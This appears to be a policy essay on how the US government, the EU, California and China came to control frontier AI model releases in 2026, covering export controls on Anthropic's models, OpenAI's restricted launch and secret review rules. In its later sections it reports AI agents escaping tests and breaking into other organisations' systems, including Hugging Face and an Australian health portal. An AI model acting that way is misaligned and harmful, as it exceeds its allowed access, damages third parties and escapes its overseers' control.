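Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. According to Reuters'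 *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), he kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

The government had shown that it could stop a frontier model within hours, but its legal authority to do so was doubtful. Export law allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. The department's letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it applied to foreigners from everywhere. It also assumed that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to accept, because someone who asks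 Fable a question receives an answer but not the model itself. The department had previously treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. But engineers can also use a finished program to reconstruct something like its original code, and the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States still don't cover finished programs. A category for model weights might have given the department a stronger case. Joe Biden's officials had planned one in the rule on chip sales that the Trump administration later repealed.

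On 23 June a legal technology company sued over the order. A court might well have ruled against the government, but Anthropic had already obeyed, and the controls ended a week later. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may give up a model long before a court decides whether it had to.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick two days before the planned launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). When the model launched on 26 June, only about 20 companies could use it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

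The company complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, but it objected to making the arrangement permanent. It pointed out that people who defend computer systems were among those kept waiting. The administration cleared the general launch on 8 July.

No order required any of this, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and both companies had confidentially filed to go public. A sudden ban is especially damaging to a company trying to attract investors. Their need for money therefore made them easier to control, the opposite of what French's complaint would suggest.

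### A licence in all but name

Ten days before the Anthropic order, Donald Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to rule out such a move. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help officials choose those partners. Under one clause, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

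The industry had helped to weaken the order. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but the White House withdrew it at the last minute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes this to the doubts of the president and his advisers and to opposition from executives. The draft had given the government 90 days with each model. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that David Sacks, by then advising from outside the White House, secured the cut to 30 days and kept the arrangement voluntary. This is one of the clearest cases of an AI investor weakening an AI rule, though Sacks had opposed regulation on principle for years.

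The events that followed gave the government more power than the abandoned draft would have. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats the result as licensing in practice. Conner sets out the reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. No single step created a licence, he argues, but officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. A developer may decline to take part, but it knows that the Commerce Department can use export controls against it.

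"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for permission and the Anthropic order had shown what could happen to a company that refused. But the system lacked the protections of an ordinary licensing law, which tells applicants what they must prove and lets them appeal. Just Security notes that the administration would have needed a statute, existing or new, to lawfully create a compulsory scheme. It got much of the same effect without asking Congress by relying on requests and a confidential letter.

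Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law based on technical facts. Conner similarly wants a temporary power to restrict models, compulsory disclosure and review by judges. He concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

### Rules the public can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the end of July but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the text, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework, and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

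On 30 October officials replied that they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. The AI pre-release review framework is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Their stated reasons for withholding it included protecting classified information and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that they refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

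Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a test of hacking ability might show attackers what to try, and a developer could train its model to pass. But officials could publish the deadlines, who decides and how to appeal without helping hackers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials gave big developers a preview of the rules but largely left out those who publish their models for anyone to download. Small developers may therefore have to guess at requirements that their larger rivals have read.

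Unpublished rules make it almost impossible to apply the test of independence. Suppose two companies submit models that are equally good at hacking, and officials clear one in a week and the other in two months. Without published rules, outsiders cannot ask which requirement the second model failed, so a fair delay looks the same as a favour to the first company. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders currently could not tell if it had.

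Political hostility is a more plausible explanation for the Anthropic order than the president's own portfolio. His accounts have held shares in Amazon and Google, which both own part of Anthropic, so hurting the company gained him nothing through those shares. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government's bad relations with Anthropic make it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company it dislikes.

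### The Pentagon dispute

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration had been bad since February. Anthropic had a military contract and its models ran on classified networks, but it forbade their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that it allow every lawful use. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". The label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. It stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the military.

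The Pentagon argued that existing law already limits surveillance and the use of weapons, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out. This is a serious argument about democratic control, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Anthropic answered that its two exceptions hadn't interfered with any mission. It also said the government's threats contradicted each other. Officials had talked of using a Cold War production law to force the company to supply its model, which implied that the military needed the model, while also calling the company a danger to the military. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at about the same time, so the Pentagon had another supplier.

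In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and the ban on federal use, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking out in public. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The administration was still defending the label in court when Conner wrote that summer.

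The sequence of events suggests that Hegseth acted mainly out of anger about the contract. The designation was a proper use of the power to stop a supplier if he believed Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces. Other agencies didn't treat Anthropic as an enemy agent. In the spring they were working closely with it on how to handle Mythos.

In June, by contrast, the administration also restricted OpenAI, even though the company's president, Greg Brockman, is a big donor to the campaign for light regulation. That counts against the idea that the rules apply only to companies out of favour. But the administration let OpenAI negotiate and gave Anthropic only an evening, although both companies had worked with the government before launch. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI hadn't.

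Political ties seem to have weakened the written rules and left officials free to be strict when they chose. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Such a policy gives companies strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House and avoid criticising it in public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, expresses concern that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics altogether.

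### Part-ownership and nationalisation

Some people would go further and have the public own the companies. Interest in the idea is no longer limited to one party. In June 2026 both Trump and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, spoke about part-ownership of AI companies. Ackerman makes the more radical proposal of seizing the companies outright, and Aschenbrenner expects the state to take charge of superintelligence for security reasons.

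In August 2025 the US government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion that earlier programmes had already promised the company. It received about 433 million shares, so each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the value of its stake. This gives the government a reason to want Intel to grow, but it has hardly any power to direct the company because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

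When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government got a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as closing plants, but gives it no claim on the profits. A similar share in an AI company could let a government veto the release of a model.

| Arrangement | Can the government block a release? | Does it gain when the company grows? |
|---|---|---|
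| Licensing law | Yes, on the grounds the law allows | Only through taxes |
| Small stake, like the one in Intel | Not through its shares | Yes |
| Golden share | Yes, if the veto covers releases | Only through taxes |
| Full ownership | Yes | Yes |

A government that fully owned an AI company would decide whether to release its models. Officials could withhold a dangerous model without stretching export law or arguing with shareholders about lost sales, and they could see safety test results without asking. But a licensing law could give them most of these powers and would let the company challenge a bad decision in court.

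Owning part of an AI company would also give the government a financial interest in the growth of a company it regulates. Suppose the government owned 20% of a company worth $1 trillion, and delaying a model for safety reasons cut the company's value by 5%. The public's shares would lose $10 billion. The official who ordered the delay would have to defend that loss to Congress, while the harm avoided might never be visible. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, even though it owned no shares in electricity companies. And if the government held shares in one AI company but not in its rivals, its safety decisions about the rivals would look suspect.

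The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' growth. It taxes corporate profits at 21%, which works much as a share of those profits would, and it takes a share of chip revenue from sales to China. Public ownership of shares would strengthen that interest. It could also fund payments to people who lose their jobs to AI, which is a reasonable argument for it but has little to do with safety.

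Price is an obstacle to the government buying whole AI companies. The Constitution requires it to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, more than a quarter of annual federal spending. A small stake or a veto would cost far less.

The Pentagon dispute is the best argument against full government ownership. A private company set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government wanted them removed. Managers of a state laboratory could have resigned in protest, but they couldn't have gone to court to keep the limits. Anyone who favors government ownership as a check on AI companies has to explain who could then refuse the government's demands.

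### Europe and California

The European Union has powers over AI companies even though it doesn't own them and most are based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

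The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, which may give the companies a defence. OpenAI never intended to sell the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so a law aimed at products may not cover models when they are most dangerous.

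The Commission is more independent of these companies than the US government is, because they are based outside Europe and Europe would lose few jobs and little tax revenue from a strict decision. The Commission could keep a model out of Europe, but it couldn't stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training or using it. The Commission also cares about growth, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act, partly to help European companies compete.

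Many AI companies are based in California, and the state collects a great deal of tax on their employees' share gains, but it has still acted against them. In October 2025 its attorney general let OpenAI restructure only after the company accepted safety conditions. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

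A lawsuit is slow and comes after the harm, but it has the openness that the June order lacked. California must state its accusation, OpenAI can answer it, and a court can make both sides produce evidence. If the case goes to trial, the public may learn more about how OpenAI supervised its tests than any voluntary report has revealed.

### China

China's leading AI developers are also private, but the Communist Party can overrule them without relying on a doubtful reading of export law. If private ownership were the main obstacle to control, China should therefore find AI much easier to govern. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which gave the fund the right to name one of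 the subsidiary's three directors.

Companies must register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, so the state's power to block models doesn't show that it blocks dangerous ones.

Even China's government has limited its controls on AI for fear of losing the race. Its 2023 rules for generative AI were softer than the earlier draft and exempted research that the public couldn't use. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and the commerce ministry promised that most AI technology could still be exported freely. Chinese companies have won users abroad largely by letting people download their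 models, which strict controls would have stopped.

The Chinese government therefore has considerable power to stop a company, at least before it puts its model online. But regulators have little independence, since the same party promotes the industry, regulates it and controls the courts. As with the AEC, this conflict of interest comes from the state's own ambitions and can exist without a shareholder.

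### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The US and Chinese governments can overrule their own companies, so private ownership didn't prevent them from agreeing on limits when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he didn't describe any. According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

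Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Both governments' written accounts of the 2024 meeting did include the narrower understanding on nuclear weapons reached there.

A spoken promise about all military decisions would be a much bigger step than the 2024 one, if it were binding. But without a text, the two sides can't check whether they mean the same thing by taking part in a decision. An officer who approves a thousand targets in a minute and one who studies each target for an hour have both taken part in some sense. Neither government has explained how it would verify the other's behaviour, and an inspector looking at a drone couldn't easily tell which of those officers had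 sent it.

The most practical result came from an earlier summit that September, after which the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital the way OpenAI's got into Australia's Medicare portal, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. That would work only if the company told Washington in time, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia.
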